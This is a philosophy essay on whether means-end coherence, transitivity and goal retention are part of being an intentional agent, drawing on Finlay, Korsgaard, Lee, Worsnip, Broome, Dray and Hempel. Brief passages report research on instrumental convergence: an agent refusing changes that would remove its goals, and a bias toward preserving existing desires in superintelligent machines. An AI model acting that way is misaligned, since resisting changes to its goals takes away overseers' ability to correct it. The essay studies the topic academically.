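# Is practical rationality part of the concept of an intentional agent?

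## The question, its terms and the possible answers

Practical rationality is the part of rationality that concerns action. It covers how an agent's intentions, preferences and choices fit with one another and with its beliefs. An intentional agent is something that acts because of what it believes and what it intends or wants. Most philosophers agree that such an agent makes some kind of mistake if it intends a result but does nothing it thinks necessary to get it, or if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They disagree about what kind of mistake this is. Some hold that rationality of this kind is part of what it is to intend or to act, a suggestion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) records at its outset. Others hold that an agent can fail to be rational in this way and still be fully an agent.

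A woman intends to catch the 8.15 train and believes that she will catch it only if she gets up and leaves now, but she stays in her chair. Nobody is holding her there, and she has not forgotten the time. "An agent takes the means to her ends" sounds like a truism, yet this woman apparently does not. One observer might reply that she cannot really intend to catch the train. Another might say that people usually do get up, and this is an exception. A third might say only that she ought to get up. All three accept the truism, but each takes it to be a different kind of claim.

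An end, or goal, is what an agent intends to bring about, and a means is an action that helps to bring it about. A means can help by causing the end, by being part of it, or by meeting a precondition for it. For example, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and registering for a conference is a precondition for attending it.

### The three constraints

The first constraint is means-end coherence. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent violates it at a time t if all of this holds:

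- she intends at t to E;
- she believes at t that she will E only if she intends at t to M;
- she does not intend at t to M.

Three of the encyclopedia's examples show why the belief in the middle is so specific. First, it must concern a necessary means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can coherently refuse to fly, since she may plan to go by sea. Second, the belief must be that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she must cause pain to do it and still not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. Third, the belief must be that the intention is necessary "at t". A new doctoral student who intends to earn the degree need not already intend to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself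 to intend it when the day comes. Likewise, the woman in the chair would not be incoherent if she thought that leaving in ten minutes would still do. The encyclopedia reports Joseph Raz's conclusion that chances to be incoherent in this sense may be very rare.

It also matters that the principle uses the word "intends" rather than "desires". Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, reaches much the same principle by repairing simpler ones, and makes this substitution only in the last repair. A person who values world peace, and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population, can rationally go on valuing peace without planning a massacre, because a desire need not involve the resolve that an intention does. An earlier repair had already removed the requirement that the person succeed in carrying out the means, since someone who sets off and falls over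 because his shoelaces are tied together is clumsy but not irrational. The final version requires only that a person intend the means or give up the end.

Means-end coherence does not require that the end be good or the belief true. A driver who wants to reach Memphis and stays on the wrong highway because he believes it is the right one is coherent. Means-end coherence is part of what philosophers now call structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes whatever their content. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out in *Structural Rationality* that we can judge it while knowing very little. We can tell that something is wrong with an applicant who intends to go to medical school, believes she must take the entrance exam and does not intend to take it. We can tell this without knowing her chances, the costs or the many other things that bear on whether her intention to go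 is wise.

The second constraint is transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip describes a philosopher planning his Saturday. He prefers working on an article to volunteering at a shelter, because he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because choosing television over the shelter would be callous. But he prefers television to the article, because he is tired. His preferences form a cycle, which is the most blatant way to break transitivity. Having no preference between the article and television would also break it.

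Transitivity is an axiom of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. In this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. No such theory can use numbers to represent a cycle of preferences. To represent the philosopher's preferences, the article would need a higher number than the shelter, the shelter a higher number than television, and television a higher number than the article, which is impossible.

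The third constraint, goal retention, requires an agent to keep an end over time, which includes refusing changes to itself that would remove the end. Unlike the other two, it compares an agent at one time with the same agent at another. Suppose the woman simply decides not to travel after all. She is now means-end coherent, but she has not kept her end. Kiesewetter and Worsnip mention a weaker requirement, with a fair amount of support, not to abandon intentions arbitrarily. Goal retention is stronger because it also rules out giving up an end after careful thought. The interesting cases concern terminal goals, which an agent holds for their own sake, because an agent has an obvious reason to drop any other goal once it stops serving a further one. Some writers derive goal retention from means-end reasoning, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. Southan, Ward and Semler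 (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, call this claim instrumental goal preservation and reject it.

### Wide and narrow scope

Suppose a politician intends to stay in power and believes that she will do so only if she intends to kill her rival. There are two ways to state what means-end coherence requires of her, and they differ only in where the phrase "rationality requires" appears.

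- Narrow scope: if she intends the end and believes the means necessary, then rationality requires her to intend the means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if she intends the end and believes the means necessary, she intends the means.

On the narrow reading, it follows by modus ponens from the two facts about her that rationality requires her to intend the murder. On the wide reading, rationality only forbids a combination of attitudes, so she can comply by intending the murder, by changing her mind about whether it is necessary, or by giving up power. If requirements of rationality also give agents reasons to comply, the narrow reading lets her create a reason for murder by adopting a wicked end. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and many prefer the wide reading because it seems to avoid this problem. In Finlay's domestic example, a husband intends to give his wife a sapphire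 ring and finds that he could get one only by stealing it. The reasonable thing is to drop the end, so an acceptable principle has to leave him that option.

One objection to the wide reading is that it treats all ways of escaping incoherence alike, though some look less rational than others. Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain this with a related requirement, to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. Forming the intention because of the belief seems like sensible reasoning, but dropping the belief merely because one lacks the intention looks like rationalisation. Another objection is that some agents may be psychologically incapable of changing. If the politician can give up neither her end nor her belief, she can become coherent only by intending the murder. On some views about how reasons carry over from ends to necessary means, the unwelcome conclusion then follows again.

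The choice of scope also affects how the constraints interact. On the wide reading, an agent can restore means-end coherence by abandoning an end, which goal retention rules out.

### What agents do, what they ought to do, and how anyone knows

"An agent takes the means to her ends" might be a description of what agents do or a claim about what they ought to do. A separate question is whether we could know it a priori, which means without observing how things happen to be, or by observation. The two questions are easy to confuse because of the stock example of a priori knowledge, that bachelors are unmarried. This is an analytic or conceptual truth, true because of what its concepts mean, and it is also a description with no exceptions. The example can make it seem that whatever we know a priori about agents must hold of every agent.

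But a claim can be both a priori and normative. The rationalists whom Finlay opposes, for example, think that reason alone requires agents to take the means to their ends, so nobody needs evidence to know that they should. They also think that agents sometimes violate this requirement, so the woman in her chair is no counterexample to their view. Similarly, a survey showing that many people hold contradictory beliefs would not refute the claim that they ought not to.

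Observation can also establish what a set of rules requires. Worsnip's example is British Victorian etiquette. A historian can be right or wrong about what it required, so its requirements are genuine. But they lack normative authority, meaning that they do not in themselves give anyone a real reason to comply. Whether a requirement of coherence exists is therefore a separate question from whether it has normative authority.

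Describing and prescribing are linked in one important way. Finlay insists that a norm must be possible to violate, since a principle that nobody could fail to satisfy cannot guide anyone. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, apply the same test to decision theory. Some economists infer people's preferences solely from what they choose. Almost any behaviour then counts as an attempt to maximise expected utility, and the theory can no longer be used to criticise a choice. One could likewise infer from the woman's staying put that this was what she most preferred. That would preserve the truism, but then nothing she might have done could have counted against it.

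A constitutive feature is part of what it is to be a thing of a certain kind. Calling a standard "constitutive" can mean that things of that kind always conform to it, mostly conform to it, are disposed to conform to it, or are just subject to it. For example, a failing heart is still a heart and is still subject to the standard of pumping blood.

### Four answers

On the *conceptual* answer, the constraint is a conceptual truth without exceptions. Finlay defends this for means-end coherence, and Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, defends it for a family of coherence requirements on belief and intention. (Immanuel Kant also called the link between willing an end and willing the means analytic, with a qualification about the influence of reason.) If they are right, the description of the woman contains a mistake. Perhaps she no longer intends to catch the train and merely wishes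 she were on it, or at this moment she does not believe she has to leave. Lee's version covers only attitudes that are active in a person's thought or action. If her intention and belief conflict but are merely stored, he argues, the requirement does not yet apply to her.

The *constitutive* answer makes rationality part of agency but allows agents to fail at it. One version sets a threshold. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, argues that a person whom timidity, idleness or depression *always* derails never really wills an end. The woman is still an agent after a single morning in the chair, but might not be after a whole life of such mornings. Korsgaard also offers a version in which willing an end means committing oneself to taking the means. People can fail to honour commitments they really have, so the woman does intend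 to catch the train but fails to do what she has committed herself to. Worsnip argues instead that intending an end partly consists in a disposition to form the intention to take the means, or else to revise the end or the belief, once one is fully aware of one's own attitudes. The woman can remain incoherent as long as she avoids putting the two thoughts together. But if she announced with complete clarity that she intends to catch the train, that she must leave now to do so, and that she has no intention of leaving, Worsnip would deny that she intends to catch it.

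On the *empirical* answer, the constraint is a generalisation about how agents behave, and the woman is an exception to it. Enough exceptions would make the generalisation false, or limit it to certain people and circumstances, but they would not cast doubt on whether the people who broke it have intentions. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that supporters of rational choice theory sometimes claim that it is empirically adequate. A regularity that no human ever broke could still be empirical in this sense. Finlay considers whether people share a universal desire, perhaps a product of evolution, to take the means to their ends. Any such desire would be contingent, as he observes, so creatures with a different history might lack it.

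On the *normative* answer, the constraint is a requirement of rationality and no part of what it takes to be an agent. The woman has the end and the belief but lacks the intention to leave, so she is irrational. She would be just as much an agent if the same thing happened every morning. Philosophers who accept the requirement disagree about whether she has any reason to be coherent.

Some of these answers are compatible with each other. Worsnip takes no firm stand on whether coherence requirements give anyone reasons, and his dispositional account fits either view. A psychologist can think both that people mostly take the means to their ends and that they ought to. But if Finlay is right that a norm must be possible to violate, the conceptual and normative answers can't both be true of the same constraint. The answer may also differ among the three constraints. Someone might take means-end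 coherence to be a conceptual truth, transitivity to be a norm that people often break, and goal retention to be neither.

For ordinary adults, the choice among the answers may make little practical difference, because most people are coherent enough most of the time. The choice matters more for a rat, a committee or a machine. If the conceptual answer is right, anything that has intentions satisfies the constraint, so an apparent violation is evidence that it lacks the intentions ascribed to it. Worsnip's dispositional claim also covers all agents, human or not. If the empirical answer is right, evidence about people supports predictions only about things that resemble people in the relevant ways.

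The difference shows up in arguments about idealised agents, which are stipulated to satisfy all the constraints of a theory of rational choice. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality would lead an agent to do if its basic desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards preserving the agent's existing desires. Gallow is testing a prediction about superintelligent machines, and his result applies to a real machine only so far as the machine conforms to the constraints he assumes. On the conceptual answer, we would have a reason to expect anything with intentions to conform. On the empirical answer, we would have to examine the machine to find out. The normative answer, taken alone, gives no reason to expect conformity.

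## The man in the burning hotel: intending an end and refusing the means

The philosopher John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. The man intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clear example of means-end incoherence.

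It is awkward for David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that only beliefs can be contrary to reason. Hume thought that reason deals in truth and falsehood, and that intentions and actions cannot be false because they do not represent the world as being any particular way. On this view, someone who goes wrong about means must be making a mistake about the facts. But the man in the hotel has the facts right. If he is irrational, the fault lies in how his intentions fit with his beliefs. (Whether his intention gives him any reason to move is a separate question, and Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, is sure that nobody acquires a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it.)

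Whether the man is incoherent depends on the details of the case. If terror had locked his muscles, he might be trying to jump and failing, which Finlay would not count as irrational. But a man who can sing happily is not frozen with terror. In the first few minutes he can coherently sit there, trusting himself to leave when the smoke gets thicker. He becomes incoherent when he believes that he must form the intention to jump now and still does not form it. A little later, when he believes that even the window can't save him, he has no means left to refuse. So the incoherence, if there is any, may last only a few seconds.

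According to the story, he still intends to live during those seconds. This doesn't prove that such a case is possible, because people can also tell stories about impossible things, such as married bachelors.

The man's expectations give one reason to doubt that he intends to live. He knows that he does not intend to go through the window, and he believes that without this intention he will die. If he puts the two together, he will conclude that he is about to die. Some philosophers think that nobody can intend a result while believing that it will not come about. If they are right, the man no longer intends to live once he reaches this conclusion. The encyclopedia reports a counterexample from Elizabeth Anscombe, about a man who is certain that he will break down under torture but is determined not to. Richard Holton uses it to argue that such a combination is possible, though it may be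 irrational. But Anscombe's man will presumably hold out for as long as he can, whereas the man in the hotel makes no attempt at all, so her example suggests that a person can intend something without expecting to succeed but doesn't show that he can intend it without trying.

### Kant's puzzle

Immanuel Kant distinguished categorical from hypothetical imperatives. A categorical imperative, such as "Help someone drowning nearby", applies to people whatever their ends. A hypothetical imperative commands an action only as a means to an end. "If you intend to live, go through the window" is hypothetical, so it stops applying to anyone who no longer intends to live.

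Kant thought it easy to explain how hypothetical imperatives are possible. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that "whoever wills the end also wills" any indispensable means within his power. By willing he meant something closer to intending than to desiring. He called the proposition analytic, but said it holds "in so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions".

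Without the proviso, the sentence seems to leave hypothetical imperatives with no function. If willing the means is part of willing the end, the man on the sill breaks no rule, because he doesn't will to live. But Kant also held that an imperative is a command to a will that can either follow it or fail to, so a command no one could break, such as telling bachelors to be unmarried, would be pointless.

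Most commentators use the proviso to solve the puzzle. They take Kant to mean that a fully rational person always wills the means to her ends, and therefore that anyone who wills an end is rationally required to will the means. On this interpretation the man does will to live, but reason lacks decisive influence on him. Lee (2018), in *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, traces the interpretation back at least to H. J. Paton in 1947 and argues against it. Even its supporters have to revise Kant's wording, because a person can coherently fail to will a means she has never heard of. As Korsgaard points out, the principle has to concern the means that a person believes to be necessary.

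### Finlay's dilemma

Finlay thinks that Kant's proposition is analytic even without the proviso, and he concludes that no norm requires us to take the means to our ends. This is his answer to an argument that rationalists use against followers of Hume, who think that every "ought" depends on some desire. The rationalists argue that if everyone ought to take the means to their ends, whatever they happen to desire, then at least one "ought" does not depend on any particular desire. Someone who accepts one such command of reason seems to have no principled ground for refusing others, including moral ones.

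He sets two criteria for a genuine command of reason. The reasonable expectation criterion requires that anyone who reasons be able to see that the command is legitimate, and that nobody have an intelligible way to challenge it. The possible violation criterion requires that it be at least logically possible to violate the command.

Simple versions of the norm are easy to violate but fail the reasonable expectation criterion. Suppose that the norm required people to take whatever is in fact a means to their ends, and that there was a staircase hidden behind the wardrobe. A guest who knew nothing about the staircase would violate the norm by not using it, but nobody could reasonably call her irrational. Nor could the norm require a guest who knows of two exits to use both. (Finlay's solution is to treat "one exit or the other" as the necessary means.) After a series of repairs, the norm requires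 a person either to intend what she believes to be the necessary means or to stop intending the end. Nobody could sensibly object to that. But Finlay argues that nobody could violate it either. Applied to the hotel, his argument runs as follows:

1. What people intend is always some action. To intend to live, in a burning hotel, is to intend to act so as to stay alive.
2. Acting so as to stay alive involves taking whatever steps staying alive requires. So someone who intends to live already intends "the necessary means", under that description.
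3. It does not follow immediately that he intends to go through the window, because what people intend depends on how they think of their actions. A woman might turn on a light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that this will startle the fish. She intends to turn on the light but does not intend to startle the fish.
4. The difference, for Finlay, is that an intention is a kind of automatic targeting. As circumstances change, the woman's deliberation keeps tracking the goal of lighting the room but not the goal of startling the fish. Her belief that the light is the necessary means to seeing the kitten singles out the feature of her action on which her end depends. As long as she has this belief, her efforts to do whatever is necessary will track turning on the light, and tracking it is what intending it amounts to. In the same way, the man's efforts to do whatever is necessary would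 track going through the window.

Finlay adds that intending to do something right now is already trying to do it. So if the man intended to live and believed he had to go through the window now, he would be trying to go through it. He is singing instead, so either he no longer intends to live or he no longer has that belief in mind.

The dilemma is that the only version of the norm people can't challenge is one they can't violate. Finlay suspects that the norm looks convincing only because "willing an end" is vague, and rationalists interpret it one way when they want the norm to be self-evident and another when they want people to be able to break it.

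The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is open to question. If an intention is a disposition to track a goal, a person might have the disposition even when it fails to operate on some occasion, just as a guard dog that sleeps through one burglary is still a guard dog. Finlay needs the tracking never to fail, and describing intention as targeting doesn't obviously guarantee this.

Finlay also defends his conclusion by reinterpreting the standard examples of people who knowingly refuse the means. An addicted smoker resolves to quit and then has another cigarette. But one more cigarette is compatible with quitting tomorrow, so abstaining now was not a necessary means. Suppose instead that he resolves never to smoke again after noon, and lights up at one o'clock. Finlay can't imagine the smoker still intending, as he lights up, never to smoke after noon. He can easily imagine that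 the smoker has switched to a new end ("this will be the last"), has resigned himself to the addiction, or is telling himself that it is still morning in another time zone. Korsgaard's example is a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters and walks away at the last moment. Finlay replies that as she walks away she no longer seems at all resolved to ride.

The hotel is a harder case for Finlay than the smoker, because the man can't put off saving his life until tomorrow. Still, Finlay can say that the man has dropped his end, and that other people's finding the story easy to imagine is no better evidence than Finlay's not finding it easy.

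Rationalists could make violation possible by letting earlier resolutions determine what a person wills now. On this view, the man resolved long ago to stay alive and has never consciously cancelled that resolution, so he is now failing to do what he wills. But Finlay imagines someone who resolved as a child never to force his own children to eat vegetables. If he never consciously cancelled this resolution, he would count as irrational when he makes his daughter eat hers, and he clearly isn't.

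Finlay has more trouble with attitudes a person has without thinking about them. If the man is so absorbed in his song that he has stopped thinking about survival, we might say he still intends to live but has overlooked the intention. Finlay suggests this may be a failure of memory rather than of practical rationality, or that strictly speaking the man does not intend to live at that moment. He also points out that rationalists' favourite examples are not about forgetfulness. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the man in the hotel has forgotten his intention.

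If Finlay is right, we can still call the man irrational in an everyday sense. Finlay's example is a footballer who commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the match. We call him irrational because a passing impulse has overridden his stable desires. Likewise, a passing urge to sing may have overridden the man's lifelong desire to live, whether or not he still has the intention.

### Lee's version of Kant, and of the man

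In *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, Lee argues that Kant held a view much like Finlay's. He first tries to show that Kant's sentence can't express a norm. The narrow-scope version of the norm can require someone to will immoral means, even if his end is good. Suppose a surgeon wills the end of saving his dying patients, and the only way to do so is to take the organs of a healthy bystander. Reason would then both require and forbid him to will the killing. The wide-scope version avoids this, but it applies to everyone, whatever their ends, which is Kant's defining mark of a categorical imperative. Kant insisted that there is only one categorical imperative, and it is about whether everyone could act on one's principle, not about means and ends. Kant also says that he is analysing the concept of willing an end, and he extracts from it willing the means, not a choice between willing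 the means and giving up the end.

Lee calls his alternative the resolute reading. On this reading, Kant is describing what willing an end involves, and the proviso is about knowledge. Kant thought we use reason to work out which means serve which ends, so reason lacks decisive influence when someone does not know the means. A few lines after the famous sentence, Kant repeats the claim and says that it holds "when I know" that only this action will produce the effect. A guest who is still looking for a way out wills to do whatever is necessary to escape, but she does not yet will to go through the window. When she learns that the window is the only way out, she wills that too. The man on the sill already knows this, so if he does not will to go through the window, he does not will to live.

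Lee answers the puzzle about imperatives by reading them as factual statements about what an end requires. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth, since each serves its purpose. In later works he calls such rules "theoretical" and gives the example of knowing how to build a mill when one wants bread. These facts can guide people because people often have an end without knowing how to achieve it. "To get out, use the window" would be useful to the guest who is looking for a door, but the singing man already knows it.

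The resolute reading fits Kant's text better than one might expect, though it gives the phrase "decisive influence" a rather unnatural meaning. But Kant could have held this view and been wrong, so Lee offers an example to make it plausible. Someone declares that he *shall* build muscle, that he knows this takes regular exercise, that he doesn't feel like exercising and so shan't, and that he shall build muscle all the same. We would understand him if he had said only that he wanted to build muscle, but as it is, we can't work out what he is committing himself to. The man in the hotel would sound just as odd if he said that he was going to get out alive, that the window was the only way out, and that he was not going to use it.

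Lee extends this argument in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, though only to attitudes that a person is currently using in thought or action. These active attitudes need not be conscious, since someone can rely on a belief as a premise without noticing that she holds it. Nor does awareness make an attitude active, since a patient in therapy can become aware of a belief that she is not using. Lee exempts inactive attitudes from the requirements because he holds that calling people irrational criticises them personally, and that people are not always open to such criticism when their inactive attitudes conflict. He grants that the argument depends on this view of irrationality.

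Suppose the singing has pushed the man's intention to live into the background. On Lee's view, he still has the intention but is not violating any requirement. If the intention were active, so that he was working out how to stay alive and using what he knows about the window, he would go out of it. I doubt many people would excuse him just because his intention was inactive. Letting one's intention to live become inactive in a burning building seems a good reason for criticism. An opponent of Lee could accept that some people with inactive conflicting attitudes are blameless, but insist that the requirement still applies to those who should have noticed the conflict.

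### Korsgaard: commitment without compliance

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, wants to explain how people can fail to take the means to ends they really have. She rejects both the Humean account and the "dogmatic rationalist" idea that people should follow hypothetical imperatives simply because a perfectly rational agent would. On her commitment view, a person who wills an end prescribes to herself both the end and the means it requires. She can break this commitment and still have willed the end, just as someone who breaks a promise has still made one.

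This gives a neat solution to Kant's puzzle. It is a conceptual truth that if the man wills to live and knows that the window is the only way out, he is committed to going through it. But it is still up to him whether he goes. If he doesn't, he is incoherent and fails by a standard he has set for himself.

It is hard to say what keeps the man committed to leaving while he sings. If his earlier decision is enough, then the childhood resolution about vegetables should also still bind. Korsgaard answers that a person has one part that wills and another part, made up of impulses and desires, that can resist. Finlay objects that actions we perform out of desire are voluntary, unlike reflexes, and so can't be external to the will. The man's desire to sing doesn't physically hold him on the sill. But people also break promises voluntarily, so the fact that he is singing voluntarily doesn't show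 that he has no commitment to leave. It does mean that Korsgaard needs other evidence that he has one.

According to the encyclopedia, R. Jay Wallace raises a different problem for Korsgaard, who holds that a person who wills an end must see something good in it and think there is a reason to pursue it. People seem able to pursue ends in which they see no good at all. Suppose the man intends to sing all twelve verses of his song but considers this completely worthless. He could still be coherent or incoherent about the means of doing so, and a theory based on endorsing one's ends would not explain why.

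### Worsnip: incoherence out of sight

Worsnip largely accepts the considerations behind Finlay's argument but thinks Finlay "overreaches" in concluding that violation is impossible. Worsnip extends his own dispositional account of intending an end into a general test for incoherence. Attitudes are incoherent when part of having them is being disposed to give up at least one under conditions of "full transparency". These conditions hold when a person knows and consciously believes that she has each of the attitudes, without self-deception or fragmentation of the mind. She need not recognise that the attitudes violate a requirement.

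In Worsnip's example, a man knows that a friend's partner is cheating on her. He intends to be the one who tells her, and he believes that the only way to do so is to call her today. He might still not intend to call, perhaps because the call would be so awkward that he avoids ever thinking about his intention and his belief at the same time. If asked afterwards, he would be wrong to deny that he had intended to tell her. But if he calmly announced that he intended to tell her, believed he could do so only by calling today, and did not intend to call, Worsnip thinks we would naturally hear it as a joke, and that someone who meant it would be confused about what an intention is.

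Broome's man can therefore be incoherent on Worsnip's account, provided that he is not fully attending to his own attitudes. The story allows for this, because he knows about the fire and the window but may not be thinking about them, and singing happily can help him avoid thinking about them.

The account's implications are less clear for a man who is fully aware of his incoherence and still sits there. Worsnip allows that people in this position may only "find it difficult" to sustain the combination. Dispositions can also fail to manifest, as when a fragile glass survives a fall because it is packed in straw. So the general test seems to leave a little room for clear-eyed incoherence, though Worsnip denies in the phone-call example that the speaker really has the intention.

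Worsnip may have discovered only a fact about human psychology, since people could find the combination hard to sustain without this being part of what an intention is. His best evidence against this objection is that we stop believing the calm speaker intends to tell his friend, rather than reacting to him as we would to someone with unusual self-control. This evidence is stronger for means-end coherence than for some other requirements. Kiesewetter and Worsnip acknowledge that the test has trouble with people who believe they ought to do something and knowingly do not intend to do it. It seems to force us to say either that such people do not exist or that they are not incoherent. The man in the hotel could be one of them, if he believes he ought to leave but has never intended to. He would then not be an example of means-end incoherence, because he would lack the end.

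### What would decide between the readings

Suppose a firefighter shouts up to the man that the window is the only way out and he has to go now. If he shrugs and says he would rather finish his song, he has given up the end, and all these philosophers can agree that he is no longer means-end incoherent.

If the man gives a start and goes through the window, Worsnip can say that he intended to live all along but had not connected that intention with what he believed it required. Finlay can reply that he had given up the intention and has just formed it again. The man's earlier actions would help decide between them. If he had laid wet towels along the bottom of the door, or phoned his wife to say he would be late for dinner, it would be more natural to say that he never stopped intending to survive.

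He might instead refuse the window but run down the staircase as soon as it becomes passable. Finlay would say that his intention was conditional. He intended to live if he could do so without going through the window, and this intention is consistent with staying on the sill. On this reading, his escape down the stairs doesn't prove that he intended to live while refusing the means, though it might seem to.

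The hardest case is a man who weeps on the sill and says he intends to live and must go now, but does not move, even though nothing prevents him. Joseph Raz thinks that feelings of conflict, guilt and remorse bear on whether someone still has an end. Broome's man is a poor example by this standard, since he is happy. Finlay replies that people can have all these feelings about ends they merely desire, or think they should have adopted. So Korsgaard could describe the weeping man as breaking his commitment, while Finlay and Worsnip could say that he longs to live but does not intend to.

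To support Korsgaard's description, we would need signs that the weeping man's intention to live still guides his plans. He might order breakfast for the next morning, or turn down an invitation because it would clash with a meeting next week. Mere wishes don't usually organise people's plans in this way. But a man who orders breakfast for a morning he expects not to see is hardly facing the facts about his situation. The more evidence we have that he still intends to live, the less reason we have to think that his attitudes are transparent to him. This favours Worsnip, because it explains why the hotel story is easy to accept but hard to tell coherently once we add that the man sees exactly what he is doing.

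### A person who never follows through

Korsgaard argues that a person who is *always* derailed not only never wills an end but does not exist as an agent, because the person's desire for the end and the desires that draw her away from it each prevail in turn, and nothing distinguishes her will from the operation of these desires.

The conclusion is plausible for extreme cases. Imagine a guest who has announced one end after another throughout his life and has never done anything that he believed any of them required. He ate when he was hungry and sang when he felt like singing. His desires explain everything he did, and it would explain nothing more to add that he also intended to learn Greek. (Donald Davidson's threshold is broader, since it applies to a person's attitudes as a whole.)

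Finlay doubts that even this much follows. On his reconstruction of the argument, I can see my actions as mine, rather than as the products of passing desires, only if I can find a lasting cause behind them, and I can identify causes only by their regular effects. He replies that without such regularity I might still be an agent but be unable to *recognise* it. The guest who never learned Greek raises the same question. We have no evidence that he has a will, but this shows that he lacks one only if an end must sometimes influence what a person does. Finlay's account of intention as targeting makes that requirement hard for him to deny.

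The more serious objection, which the encyclopedia credits to Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver, is that Korsgaard's argument does not explain what is wrong with a single lapse. She offers the argument as the reason a person must take the means to her ends, but one failure threatens her agency only if enough other failures accompany it. Finlay compares the advice to brush one's teeth, which people can reasonably ignore many times without losing their teeth. Korsgaard could respond that acting now already involves thinking of oneself as acting on other occasions. But if this means that someone who does not take the means is not acting at all, then nobody can violate the principle, and it fails Finlay's possible violation criterion.

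So the argument supports a threshold for being an agent, though it does not establish where the threshold lies. The man in the hotel is presumably well above it, since he booked a room, packed a bag and found his way there. One refusal, even a fatal one, does not reduce those actions to the mere play of his desires.

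## A historian explains a decision: rationality as an empirical premise

Broome stipulates what the man in the hotel intends and believes, and the puzzle is what the man then does. Historians usually start with what someone did and have to work out which beliefs and ends led him to do it. But if people can have an end and refuse to take the means to it, finding the beliefs and ends may not be enough to explain the action. In the 1950s and 1960s, the philosophers William Dray and Carl Hempel disagreed about what else the explanation needs.

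One of Dray's examples is the decision by Louis XIV of France to withdraw military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688. This left the Dutch leader William of Orange free to invade England and take the throne from James II. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called the decision the greatest mistake of Louis's life. He explained that Louis was annoyed with James, who had just refused his help, but had also calculated that if William landed in England, there would be civil war and long troubles, and meanwhile Louis could conquer Europe at leisure. But the new English regime was unexpectedly solid.

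### Dray: the thing to have done

Dray (1957), in *Laws and Explanation in History*, calls this a rational explanation. It reconstructs the agent's calculation and shows that what he did "would have been the thing to have done" if the situation had been as he saw it. Louis need not have gone through the calculation in his head. Dray's account also covers snap decisions, for which the historian supplies the reasoning the agent would have given if asked.

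The historian also doesn't have to think the calculation was a good one. Louis was wrong about England, but he had reasons, and those are enough to explain his decision. Still, she can't simply record whatever reasons he gave. If he had said that he withdrew because it was a Tuesday, she would have to find out what he believed about Tuesdays before she could understand his thinking.

So for Dray the explanation includes an appraisal. It relies on what he calls a principle of action, of the form "in a situation of this type, the thing to do is X". Unlike a law of behaviour, such a principle can hold despite exceptions. Suppose another king had the same beliefs and ends as Louis and kept his army where it was. That would falsify a law that all such kings withdraw, but not necessarily the principle that withdrawing is the thing to do, because the other king may just have been foolish. Dray concedes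 that many exceptions would count against a principle, but he thinks that we could keep it even then, and that it would still explain the actions that accorded with it.

Dray describes a standing presumption that people act for sufficient reasons. It leads historians to look for unusual beliefs or purposes before they give up on finding a rationale, but sometimes they have to give up. The historian I. D. Jones found "no logic or reason" in English politics just before the return of Charles II, and he explained some of Oliver Cromwell's decisions by Cromwell's habit of acting on impulse. Dray writes that it is "just a dogma" to insist a priori that all actions have a rationale, although one could make the claim analytic by defining "action" suitably. He therefore disagrees with the conceptual answer, at least if it is meant to cover everything we ordinarily call an action.

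### Hempel: the missing premise

Dray was arguing against a theory that Hempel had done much to develop. On this theory, to explain an event is to show that we should have expected it, given particular facts and general laws. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel gives the example of soap bubbles that swell out from under a hot glass standing upside down on a plate. The glass warms the air trapped inside it, and by the gas laws the air expands. This explains the bubbles without any claim that expanding was the appropriate thing for the air to do.

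Hempel thinks that the appraisal is equally idle in the case of Louis. If we know that withdrawing was the rational thing to do, we have grounds for believing that it would have been rational for Louis to withdraw. We have no grounds yet for believing that he did. Hempel fills the gap like this:

1. Louis was in a situation of type C. (This covers his ends and his beliefs, including his belief about an English civil war.)
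2. Louis was a rational agent at the time.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will withdraw.
4. Therefore, Louis withdrew.

The only line between the first and the last in Dray's version is that in C the thing to do is to withdraw. Hempel turns that line into a generalisation about how rational agents behave, and adds that Louis was a rational agent. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets Dray's version beside another version of Hempel's schema, in which rational agents in C will only "probably" do X, so the premises make the withdrawal likely but don't guarantee it.

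Dray could reply that Trevelyan's readers already know that Louis withdrew. They want to see the point of it, which for Dray is different from learning that Louis tended to do that sort of thing. Dray seems right about what readers want, but his two premises would be just as true if Louis had seen every advantage in withdrawing and stayed where he was out of inertia, so they can't explain why he withdrew rather than stayed.

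Hempel also doubts that there is always one rational thing to do. Suppose you may draw one ball from either of two urns, one holding platinum and lead balls and the other gold and silver, in unknown proportions. A cautious rule compares the worst outcomes and picks gold and silver. A hopeful rule compares the best outcomes and picks platinum and lead. Theorists have defended both as rules of rational choice. Louis was in a similar position if he had no idea how likely a civil war was. Hempel raises this as a problem for Dray, but it is equally a problem for Hempel's own third line, since "any rational agent will withdraw" is false if some rational agents are cautious. He deals with it by initially limiting the schema to simple cases with an agreed criterion.

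### Can anyone check that Louis was rational?

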